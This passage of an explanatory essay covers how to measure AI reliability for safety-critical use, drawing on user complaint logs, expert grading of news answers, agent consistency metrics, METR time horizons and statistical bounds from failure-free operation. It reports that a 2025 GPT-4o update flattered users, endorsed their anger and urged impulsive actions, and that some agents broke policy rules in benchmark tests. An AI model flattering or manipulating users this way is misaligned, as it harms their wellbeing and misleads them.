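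OpenAI caught its own failure much faster. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged impulsive actions, which OpenAI acknowledged could be a safety problem for users' mental health. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) attributes the withdrawal to widespread reports from users.

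OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the update did well on standard tests before release and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. A log of complaints from that trial would therefore have contained little to worry about. A few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It had also begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. These ratings measure whether people like an answer, and in this case people liked answers that were bad for them.

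The third case resembles the first. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traces complaints from the spring of 2026 to three changes in Claude Code and related products:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, to cut long delays. It did this deliberately and told users in the product, so this part was not really silent. It reversed the decision on 7 April.
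- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the record of Claude's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. Claude carried on working but became forgetful and repetitive. The bug had got past human and automated code reviews and several layers of tests, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

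The changes affected different users at different times, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes the reported symptoms as wildly different. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce any of them at first, and the company credits users' reports with identifying the problems. Claude's API was unaffected, so a customer who tested the model through the API would have found nothing wrong, while a colleague using Claude Code got worse work from the same model.

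Anthropic later gave the faulty code change of 26 March, along with the rest of the relevant code, to its newer model Opus 4.7, which found the bug, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. A stronger automated reviewer might have stopped this fault before release, though it would not have helped with the first change, which was a matter of judgement about what users wanted.

These cases are public because users noticed them, so they don't show that users are good at noticing silent failures. A decline that nobody complained about would have left no postmortem, and the three examples give no indication of how many such declines there are. Prompt notices are not always informative either. The first notice in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), for example, does not specify whether the answers had become slower or worse.

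### From recorded errors to actual errors

Where users are the detectors, the number of errors on record depends on two quantities:

recorded error rate = true error rate × share of errors noticed

Service logs include a wrong answer only if a user notices and reports it. Suppose a service gives a million answers, 1% of them are wrong, and users report 2% of the wrong ones. There are 10,000 wrong answers and 200 reports, so the log shows an error rate of 0.02%, a fiftieth of the true rate. If every error were dangerous, 0.02% would fall in the safety integrity level (SIL) 3 band for failures per demand, whereas the true 1% is the lowest rate in the less strict SIL 1 band.

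The operator cannot determine the true error rate from the log alone. A recorded error rate of 0.02% is equally consistent with a service that is wrong 0.02% of the time and whose users report every error, and with one that is wrong 10% of the time and whose users report one error in 500. If the reports are genuine, the record establishes only a minimum error rate. This is why the rules for using past service as safety evidence require that every failure be detected.

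Nobody has published the share of errors that chatbot users notice, but it is probably low. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Some of the others will recognise a mistake from their own knowledge, but they will not discover that a cited page fails to support the answer. People who completely trust AI to summarise information accurately have little reason to check its answers, and BBC research from 2025 found this level of trust in just over a third of UK adults and almost half of those under 35.

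The share of errors that users notice must also vary with the kind of error. Anyone can see a Thai greeting in an English paragraph, but readers who don't already know the correct dose may not notice a plausible one that is twice as high. A log of user reports therefore overrepresents blatant errors, which are often less dangerous because a person who sees that an answer is garbled won't act on it.

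The same arithmetic suggests why Anthropic could not identify its routing fault at first. Suppose the hypothetical service, with its million answers and 200 reports a day, develops a fault that misroutes 0.8% of requests, and one misrouted request in ten gets a wrong answer that would otherwise have been right. That makes 800 extra errors a day and, at a 2% reporting rate, 16 extra reports. If reports are independent of one another, chance alone moves a daily count of 200 up or down by about 14, so a rise of 16 on any one day looks like noise. When the fault grows to 16% of requests, it produces 320 extra reports a day, which would be hard to miss. The numbers are invented, but the pattern matches Anthropic's account, in which early complaints looked like ordinary variation and negative reports spiked on 29 August.

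Reports can also be mistaken, which makes a service's record look worse than its actual performance. If users wrongly complain about one correct answer in 10,000, the million answers produce 99 false reports alongside the 200 true ones, so a third of the reports are false. In Microsoft's data, 6.6% of the AI incidents that people reported were false alarms.

Changes in the recorded error rate over time can also mislead. Suppose the company improves its model so that the share of wrong answers falls from 1% to 0.8%. It also adds a prominent button for reporting errors, which raises the share of wrong answers that users report from 2% to 4%. The recorded rate then rises from 0.02% to 0.032%, although the service has become more accurate. It can also fall when a service becomes less accurate, if the new model's mistakes are harder to spot.

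### What expert graders find in everyday answers

Experts can find wrong answers that service records miss by grading a set of answers instead of waiting for complaints. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC did this for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which extended the earlier BBC study to 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. In May and June 2025, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 core questions that audiences had asked, such as how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers on five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, slanted wording attributed to the broadcaster, and context. They rated each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each criterion. In a toolkit for developers,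 the EBU and BBC describe a significant issue as one that "could materially mislead the user".

By that standard 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common problem:

| Significant issue | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including altered quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| Any of the five criteria | 45% |

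The 20% figure is more useful for the formula because the 45% can include true answers whose links lead to the wrong page. Gemini also had an outsized effect on the 45%, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with no more than 24% for any of the other three assistants. Of the 2,709 answers, 20% is about 540 with serious factual problems. The researchers had already excluded refusals and failed attempts, so all of these answers had reached the user as normal responses.

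One of Gemini's answers shows how hard such errors can be to notice. Radio France asked it, in French, whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini presented a joke from a satirical radio segment as news reporting and misquoted the segment. The link it cited as its Radio France source led to a video from the Telegraph, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information. To a reader who did not open the link, the answer would have appeared to come from a respected broadcaster.

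The assistants declined only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), down from 3% in the first BBC round. Users can see when an assistant refuses to answer. If it now attempts questions it would once have declined and gets some of them wrong, those failures are harder to see, and the service will appear to run more smoothly.

These percentages are not error rates for AI assistants in general. News is a hard subject, especially while a story is still developing. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had significant issues, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The questions also asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which gave them more chances to get the sourcing wrong. The graders worked for organisations with an interest in the result. The broadcasters want more control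 over how AI companies use their journalism, and the EBU (2025) states in its press release that they are pressing regulators to enforce existing law. Their grades still deserve weight because journalists are well placed to tell whether an answer misquotes their own reports, but other graders should assess the answers too.

The figures are also dated, because the companies have since replaced the models behind all four assistants. The BBC's own results had already improved between the two rounds, from 51% of answers with significant issues to 37%. Because the assistants keep changing, the research needs to be repeated, and the EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to do this on a rolling basis.

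A company could audit its service better by having experts grade a random sample of answers from real use. Suppose they grade 1,000 answers from the hypothetical service and find 10 wrong. The true error rate is then about 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. Dividing the recorded rate of 0.02% by the ends of that interval suggests that users report between 1% and 4% of errors. With that estimate the company could start to interpret its complaint log, at least until the model or its users change. Privacy is part of the obstacle, because experts have to read people's conversations to grade the answers. Anthropic restricts that access even for engineers investigating a known fault, and after the 2025 bugs it promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems instead. Such tests can catch server faults, but the company supplies the questions, so the error rate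 may be higher or lower than in real use.

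## What an average error rate hides

Grading a random sample of answers gives a service's average error rate, but two systems with the same average can fail in very different ways. Suppose two AI systems each complete 90% of their tasks correctly. One is erratic: it has a 10% chance of failing on any task, every time. The other has a blind spot: it always fails on the same tenth of tasks and always succeeds on the rest. If someone sets the same task five times, the chance that the erratic system gets it right every time is

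0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

whichever task it is. The system with the blind spot gets all five right on 90% of tasks and none right on the other 10%.

Staff can find the blind spot quickly by repeating each task. The erratic system would fail five times out of five on only one task in 100,000, so a task that fails every time is almost certainly in a blind spot. If the failing tasks share a feature that staff can recognise beforehand, such as being doses for infants, a hospital can send them to a pharmacist and leave the system the rest, on which it makes no errors. Withdrawing a tenth of the erratic system's tasks would still leave a 10% error rate on the remainder, because no such feature predicts its failures.

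If the erratic system's errors are independent, asking it three times and taking the majority answer cuts its error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Voting doesn't correct a blind spot, however, and it is only possible when the decision can wait for three answers.

Testers cannot use a service log to distinguish the two systems, because users rarely submit the same task five times and compare the results. Testers have to repeat tasks deliberately.

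### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University include such repetition in their study of agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a database. They derive four dimensions of reliability, and twelve measures of them, from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields.

| Dimension | Question | What the study measures |
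|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the same task turn out the same way each time? | Success or failure, the types and order of actions, and the cost |
| Robustness | Does performance hold up when conditions change slightly? | Accuracy with faulty tools, reformatted data or reworded instructions, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Does the agent's stated confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them |
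| Safety | How bad are the failures? | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how severe the breaches are |

Outcome consistency is the measure that separates the two hypothetical systems. Let *p̂ₜ* be the share of runs of task *t* that succeed, and let *T* be the number of tasks. Then

outcome consistency = (1/*T*) × Σ (2*p̂ₜ* − 1)²

The formula doubles each task's success rate, subtracts 1, squares the result, and averages over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves the same refund request three times out of five. That task scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04.

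The erratic system scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 on every task. The system with the blind spot scores 1² on nine-tenths of its tasks and (−1)² on the rest, so its average is 1. With only five runs per task, the erratic system's measured score would average about 0.71, because a short series of runs tends to make a system look more consistent than it is. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so a perfect score does not prove quality.

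Calibration compares an agent's stated confidence with its results. Testers sort the tasks into groups of similar confidence. If group *b* contains *n_b* of the *N* tasks, with average confidence *c̄_b* and a share *ȳ_b* of successes, then

calibration = 1 − Σ (*n_b*/*N*) × |*ȳ_b* − *c̄_b*|

The score is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate across the groups, weighted by each group's share of the tasks. An agent that reports 90% confidence in every answer but is right 55% of the time scores 0.65. If a software team lets such an agent automatically block changes whenever its confidence exceeds 85%, the agent will block many sound changes.

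A well-calibrated system may still not show which answers need checking. Both hypothetical systems would score a perfect 1 for calibration if they reported 90% confidence on every task, but those reports would not help identify the tenth of tasks that fail. The study measures the ability to separate successes from failures as discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Reporting 90% on every task would score 0.91. The system with the blind spot would score 1 if it instead reported 0% on the tasks it fails and 100% on the others.

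Rabanser and colleagues connect predictability to a case at Air Canada. The airline's chatbot told a customer that they could claim a bereavement discount after travel, which the airline's policy did not allow. The chatbot's answer showed no sign of doubt, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. With a confidence score that dropped on policy questions, the airline could have sent this one to a member of staff.

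### What five runs per task revealed

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on tasks from two existing benchmarks. It used 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. It also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and excluded the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them.

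Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also had another model write five paraphrases of each instruction, injected faults into the agents' tools with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of data and tool descriptions. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. A language model then judged whether the agent had broken any rules, such as the rule to verify a customer's identity.

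Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of each word. The researchers set it to zero where a model allowed it, but results still varied. One reason is that rounding in the calculations varies slightly with how many other requests the server is processing at once. Traffic can therefore change an answer without causing a fault that a service log would record.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, even though accuracy rose substantially. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The separate dimensions moved very differently:

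- Outcome consistency stayed low across all the models. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from one run to the next but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve a task.
- Most models coped well with faulty tools and reformatted data. Rewording the instruction caused more trouble, and how much varied widely between models, with modest improvement in the newest.
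- Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models got worse.
- Recent models broke the rules much less often. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common breach, and severe breaches were rare.

In safety-critical use, better calibration helps an operator decide how far to trust the agent overall, but weak discrimination leaves the operator unsure which answers to send for checking. The agent's trouble with paraphrases also matters, because two nurses will not word the same question identically.

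Errors in a benchmark can distort these scores. When the researchers compared the full set of τ-bench airline tasks with the 26 sound ones, predictability and safety looked better on the sound tasks for almost every agent. An agent that is confident and right appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, so bad answer keys are unlikely to explain why agents are inconsistent.

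Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a narrow slice of what agents do, and that they tried only one scaffold (the software connecting a model to its tools) on each. The language model that judged safety can be wrong, and other researchers might reasonably choose different measures. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the most accurate settings. The τ-bench results call for particular caution because each of the 26 tasks accounts for almost 4% of the score.

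### Why safety stays out of the overall score

The study's overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety has a separate score:

safety = 1 − (probability of a breach × average severity of a breach)

A minor breach has a severity of 0.25, a moderate one 0.5 and a severe one 1. By this formula, an agent that does catastrophic harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99 for safety. If safety counted for a quarter of the overall score, those catastrophes would lower the overall score by only 0.0025, and a small change in running costs might affect it more. The researchers therefore treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint that good results elsewhere cannot offset.

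The separate safety score is also an average and has the same weakness on a smaller scale. An agent that commits a minor breach in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a severe breach in 1%, although few operators would regard the two as equivalent. The study reports the frequency and severity of breaches separately, and a buyer needs both figures. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for testing agents in that industry, adopts the Princeton measures but combines none of them into a composite. It also calls for testers to set a minimum acceptable result for each measure before the runs begin.

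### Whether greater capability makes separate measures redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two models with equal accuracy can fail in quite different patterns. They accept that greater capability would by itself produce reliability only at the limit of perfect accuracy, where an agent would also be consistent and could truthfully report full confidence. Current models, they say, are far from that limit on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder ones.

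The formula gives the objection some support even when accuracy is below 100%. An agent with average accuracy *a* must have an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%, so a large enough gain in accuracy must raise consistency. But at 99% accuracy, the consistency score is no longer much help in telling whether the remaining failures are scattered or all concern infants' doses. Finding that out requires looking at the results task by task.

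Tests of newer models show that consistency can improve faster than accuracy. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, running each one 20 times. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was also in the Princeton study, succeeded on 46% of single runs. It completed 44 tasks in all 20 runs and 77 in none. On the remaining tasks, about three-quarters of the total, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Its estimated chance of completing a randomly chosen task 20 times in a row was about 12%.

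The later GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58% of single runs and had an estimated 47% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. If its failures had occurred at random across all tasks, that chance would have been about 1 in 50,000. Most of its failures must therefore fall on the same tasks, so it is much closer to the system with the blind spot than to the erratic one. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, single-run success rose by 12 percentage points and repeated success by 35. This is one company's models on one benchmark, but it is a good reason not to assume that the Princeton study's nearly flat trend holds for the newest models.

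Measuring repeated success separately from accuracy still adds information. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single runs but second on repeated success, so a buyer who looked at accuracy alone would have passed over one of the most dependable models. Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 94% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, yet its estimated chance of 20 successes in a row was under 18%. A demonstration that showed only the best of several attempts would make it look much more reliable than it is.

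Some kinds of task defeat many models. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks. In one category, 11 of 13 agents did not get a single task fully right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11% of the tasks. Switching to another model would probably not help. Tasks that agents fail this regularly are good candidates to withhold from them, provided that staff can recognise such a task before an agent acts on it.

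Real agents usually combine both patterns of failure. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. An operator could automate the first group, withhold the last from the agent, and use repeated attempts or human review for the rest. However, an agent that succeeds on five or even 20 runs in a row may still fail often enough to matter for safety.

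### Task length at 50% and 80% success

How capable a model appears also depends on the success rate the tester requires. METR, a non-profit research institute, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given probability. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and AI agents are usually several times faster. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the institute runs each agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

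METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. METR's figures for models released earlier in 2026 show how much shorter the horizon becomes at 80%:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
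|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February | 6 h 30 min | 47 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min |
| GPT-5.4 | March | 5 h 42 min | 54 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April | probably at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min |

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the length of tasks a model can handle to about a quarter for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about a tenth for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 handles tasks twice as long as Gemini 3.1 Pro does at 50%, but shorter ones at 80%.

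An agent may always succeed on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and always fail on others. METR examined the results of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its outcome consistency would be about 0.67, whereas an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.

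The horizons themselves are imprecise. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The human task times used to fit the curve are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in them as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single model's figure.

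Horizons may be much shorter for work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' own data with a METR-style estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models in September 2026. By Naam's ratios, the horizon at the same success rate is about 12 minutes for work at OpenAI and 9 minutes for work at Google. The size of the gap is doubtful because the 26.7-hour figure is a reconstruction from a different index of model ability. Shorter horizons inside the companies are still plausible, since METR's tasks are cleaner and better specified than most real work.

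Both of METR's thresholds are very low by the standards of safety engineering. An 80% success rate means one failure in five, whereas even the least strict safety integrity level allows no more than one dangerous failure in ten demands. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike.

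Extending the fitted curves is not a reliable way to estimate the missing 99% horizon. It would give about 19 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6 and about four minutes for Gemini 3.1 Pro, twelve times as long, even though Gemini has the shorter 50% horizon. The calculation assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending either model's curve to 99% means passing through that range.

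## What a record without failures says about rare failures

Suppose a pharmacist checks 300 answers from a hospital's dosing assistant and finds every dose correct. The assistant may be nearly perfect, but it may also get one dose in 500 wrong, because an assistant with that error rate has a 55% chance of answering 300 questions without an error. A clean record rules out high failure rates but not low ones, and some of those low rates may still be too high for a safety-critical decision.

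### How much clean operation each level needs

Let *p* be the probability of failure on each demand, and suppose that demands are independent of one another. The chance that *n* demands in a row all pass is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

If *p* is 1 in 100, the chance of passing 300 demands is 4.9%, and a larger *p* makes it smaller still. Statisticians commonly reject any failure rate that would have had less than a 5% chance of producing the record, so 300 clean answers put the upper bound at about 1 in 100. Setting e^(−*np*) equal to 0.05 gives *np* = ln 20, or about 3. Setting it equal to 0.01 gives about 4.6. Hence

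95% upper bound on *p* ≈ 3/*n*

99% upper bound on *p* ≈ 4.6/*n*

The 95% means that an assistant worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It is not the probability that this assistant is better than the bound.

Ladkin and Littlewood apply these rules to the safety integrity levels. The years in brackets assume one copy of the software running continuously.

| Level | Clean demands for 95% | Clean demands for 99% | Clean hours for 95% | Clean hours for 99% |
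|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 46 | 300,000 (34 years) | 460,000 |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 460 | 3 million (340 years) | 4.6 million |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30 million (3,400 years) | 46 million |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300 million (34,000 years) | 460 million |

An AI service that gives a million answers a day takes about 43 minutes to handle the 30,000 demands needed to show SIL 4 per demand, but an expert spending five minutes on each answer would need 2,500 hours to check them. If the hospital relies on users' complaints instead, and users report a share *s* of failures, the bound weakens to 3/(*n* × *s*). At a reporting rate of 2%, showing SIL 4 takes 1.5 million demands without a complaint, and the hospital has to know that rate.

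Ladkin and Littlewood set several conditions, including perfect failure detection, a constant probability of failure, and software that starts each demand from the same state. A chatbot that remembers earlier messages breaks the last of these unless testers count a whole conversation as one demand. Another condition is that the software always gives the same output for the same input, which a language model does not do. This matters less, because a model whose answers vary randomly still has a fixed average chance of failure if the mix of inputs stays the same.

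The inputs must also have the same distribution in future use as in the record, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that a "similar" one is not enough. They describe software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs, which never occurs in the record. If a new user's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software will occasionally stop performing its normal function, even though the old and new inputs match in every other respect.

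### Even odds of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini ask a more direct question: if a program has run for *t₀* hours without failing, what is the chance that it will run for another *t* hours? They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, so the chance of surviving *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). An observer with no prior knowledge gives every value of λ the same weight. After *t₀* clean hours, Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, changes those weights to *t₀*e^(−λ*t₀*). Averaging the chance of survival over them gives

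∫ e^(−λ*t*) × *t₀*e^(−λ*t₀*) dλ = *t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

A program that has run for *t₀* hours without failure has an even chance of running for another *t₀* hours without failure. After 1,000 such hours, it has a 90% chance of lasting another 111 hours, a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the observer would need to have already seen a billion, which would take a single copy about 114,000 years.

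Littlewood and Strigini concede that giving every failure rate equal weight is unrealistic, since observers usually know something about how a program was built. They therefore work out what an observer would have to believe before testing. Suppose a program must have a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, and testers can run it for only 1,000. In one of their examples, an observer who puts that chance at 50% after the test must already have put it at 45.8% beforehand. The test added about four percentage points, so almost all of the confidence has to come from other evidence, such as the design, the verification work or the history of similar products.

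Evidence from a development method's earlier products has limits too. If all ten products made with a method were ultra-reliable, and we know nothing else about the method, the chance that the next one will be ultra-reliable is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and software engineers have no accepted way to measure resemblance.

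Fixing each failure as it appears brings diminishing returns, because testers find the frequent faults early and are left with the rare ones. In test data from a command-and-control system, raising the mean time to failure by a factor of 3.6 took almost 12 times as much total running time. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

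### Why three failures outweigh 300 successes

Failures are far more informative than successes when the target is strict. The table gives the chance of each result in 300 independent demands.

| True failure probability | No failures | Three or more failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 0.0004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 58% |

A few failures can show that a system is not reliable enough in far fewer trials than it takes to show that it is. Suppose the hospital needs a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and thinks the system's is equally likely to be that or 1 in 1,000. After 300 successes, the hospital's confidence in the better figure rises only from 50% to 57%. Three failures in 300 trials would all but rule out the better figure, because a system that good would fail three times in only about four of every million such tests.

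This holds only when the failures come from the same task and the same inputs as the intended use. Three outages or three wrong answers about the news do not show that an assistant gets three doses in 300 wrong. If testers chose hard questions, the failure rate in ordinary use may be much lower. If one fault hit three users in the same minute, that is closer to one failure than three. The company may also have fixed the fault, although Littlewood and Strigini note that confidence in a fix has to come from a long run without failures afterwards.

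### Belief that the software has no faults

Some engineers reply that the calculation leaves out a possibility. Software that contains no faults at all never fails, however long it runs. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, build a theory of certification on this. Let *f* be the probability that the software is free of dangerous faults, and *q* the chance that it fails on a demand if it is not. Then

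probability of surviving *n* demands = *f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The first term does not shrink as *n* grows. If *f* is 0.9 and *q* is 1 in 1,000, the software has just over a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 demands. If the software certainly has faults and *q* is the same, the chance is about 1 in 22,000.

The theory is meant to explain how regulators can approve an airliner after perhaps only 1,000 test flights, when the fleet may make between 100 million and a billion flights. According to the theory, months of reviewing requirements and code raise *f*, and the flight tests guard against the remaining possibility. Rushby and colleagues offered it as a hypothesis and proposed ways to check it, such as asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail because of flawed low-level requirements.

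A clean record strengthens the belief that software has no faults, and a strong prior belief makes the record better evidence of future reliability. If *f* was 0.9 before the software ran, then after any clean record its chance of running for the same length of time again without failure is at least 97%, even with the least favourable value of *q*. If *f* was 0.1, that minimum falls to 48%. Language models make ordinary mistakes in everyday use, so nobody can reasonably give them a high *f*. The argument is better suited to a simple program placed around the model, such as one that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum.

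### Building confidence in stages

Rushby and colleagues also point out that on the first day a regulator needs only enough confidence for perhaps six months with a few aircraft, not for the whole life of the fleet. If those months pass without failure, they become evidence for the next six months with more aircraft.

If there is no prior knowledge and each new stage adds a ninth to the record so far, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives each stage a 90% chance of passing without a failure. The chance of getting through seven such stages is 0.9⁷, or 48%, and by then the record has roughly doubled. The formula gives the same 48% for adding all those hours at once, so expanding in stages doesn't make a failure less likely over the same total use. It does limit how many people are exposed before the first failure, and it gives the operator a chance to stop.

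An operator can stop a rollout only after noticing a failure, and the users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release seemed to like it. If failures go unnoticed during a stage of the rollout, completing that stage raises confidence without justification.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Both replies depend on prior beliefs, and a full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify that much detail, and when the record contains no failures, the details they invent can determine the answer. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that evidence can support, then takes the lowest confidence that any full set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs would give.

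Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start from a belief of strength θ that the failure probability is no higher than an engineering goal, ε. They also assume that it cannot be lower than some tiny floor. The assessor wants confidence in a looser bound, *b*. After a clean record, the most sceptical set of beliefs puts the good systems exactly at ε and all the others just above *b*, so

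confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

The paper's example is a driverless car that has to match human drivers, who had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in the US in 2013. The engineering goal is 100 times stricter. The last column applies the same formula to a system that can fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, with a goal of 1 in 100,000.

| Method | Fatality-free miles for 95% | Clean demands for 95% |
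|---|---|---|
| Classical (3/*n*) | 275 million | 30,000 |
| Conservative, θ = 0.1 | 476 million | 57,000 |
| Conservative, θ = 0.9 | 69 million | 8,300 |

A strong prior belief cuts the required testing to about a quarter, and a weak one nearly doubles it. At θ = 0.95 the formula requires no testing at all, so readers of such a result should ask first where θ came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulations and the verification of simple safety subsystems. No amount of clean operation gives any confidence in a bound stricter than ε under their method, because the stated prior beliefs do not cover bounds below ε.

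One failure reverses the advantage. If one fatality occurs, a standard calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion miles to support a bound of 4.12 fatal events per billion miles, while the conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even with θ at 0.9. The conservative figure is higher because a sceptic can now suppose that the good systems are all close to perfect, in which case the fatality almost certainly came from a bad one.

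### When the tests are not independent

Every bound so far assumes that demands are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) drop that assumption in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. Their model has two unknowns, the probability of failure on demand and the probability that a failure is followed by another. If the second probability is 1, a system either fails every test or passes every test. A system with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 would have a 99.99% chance of a perfect record, whether the testers run ten tests or ten million.

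Suppose an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails on no more than 1 demand in 100,000, and needs to be confident that it fails on no more than 1 in 10,000. In the last column, the assessor also believes there is a 5% chance that failures cluster. The figures are worst cases calculated from the model.

| Clean tests | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
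|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99% | under 0.1% |

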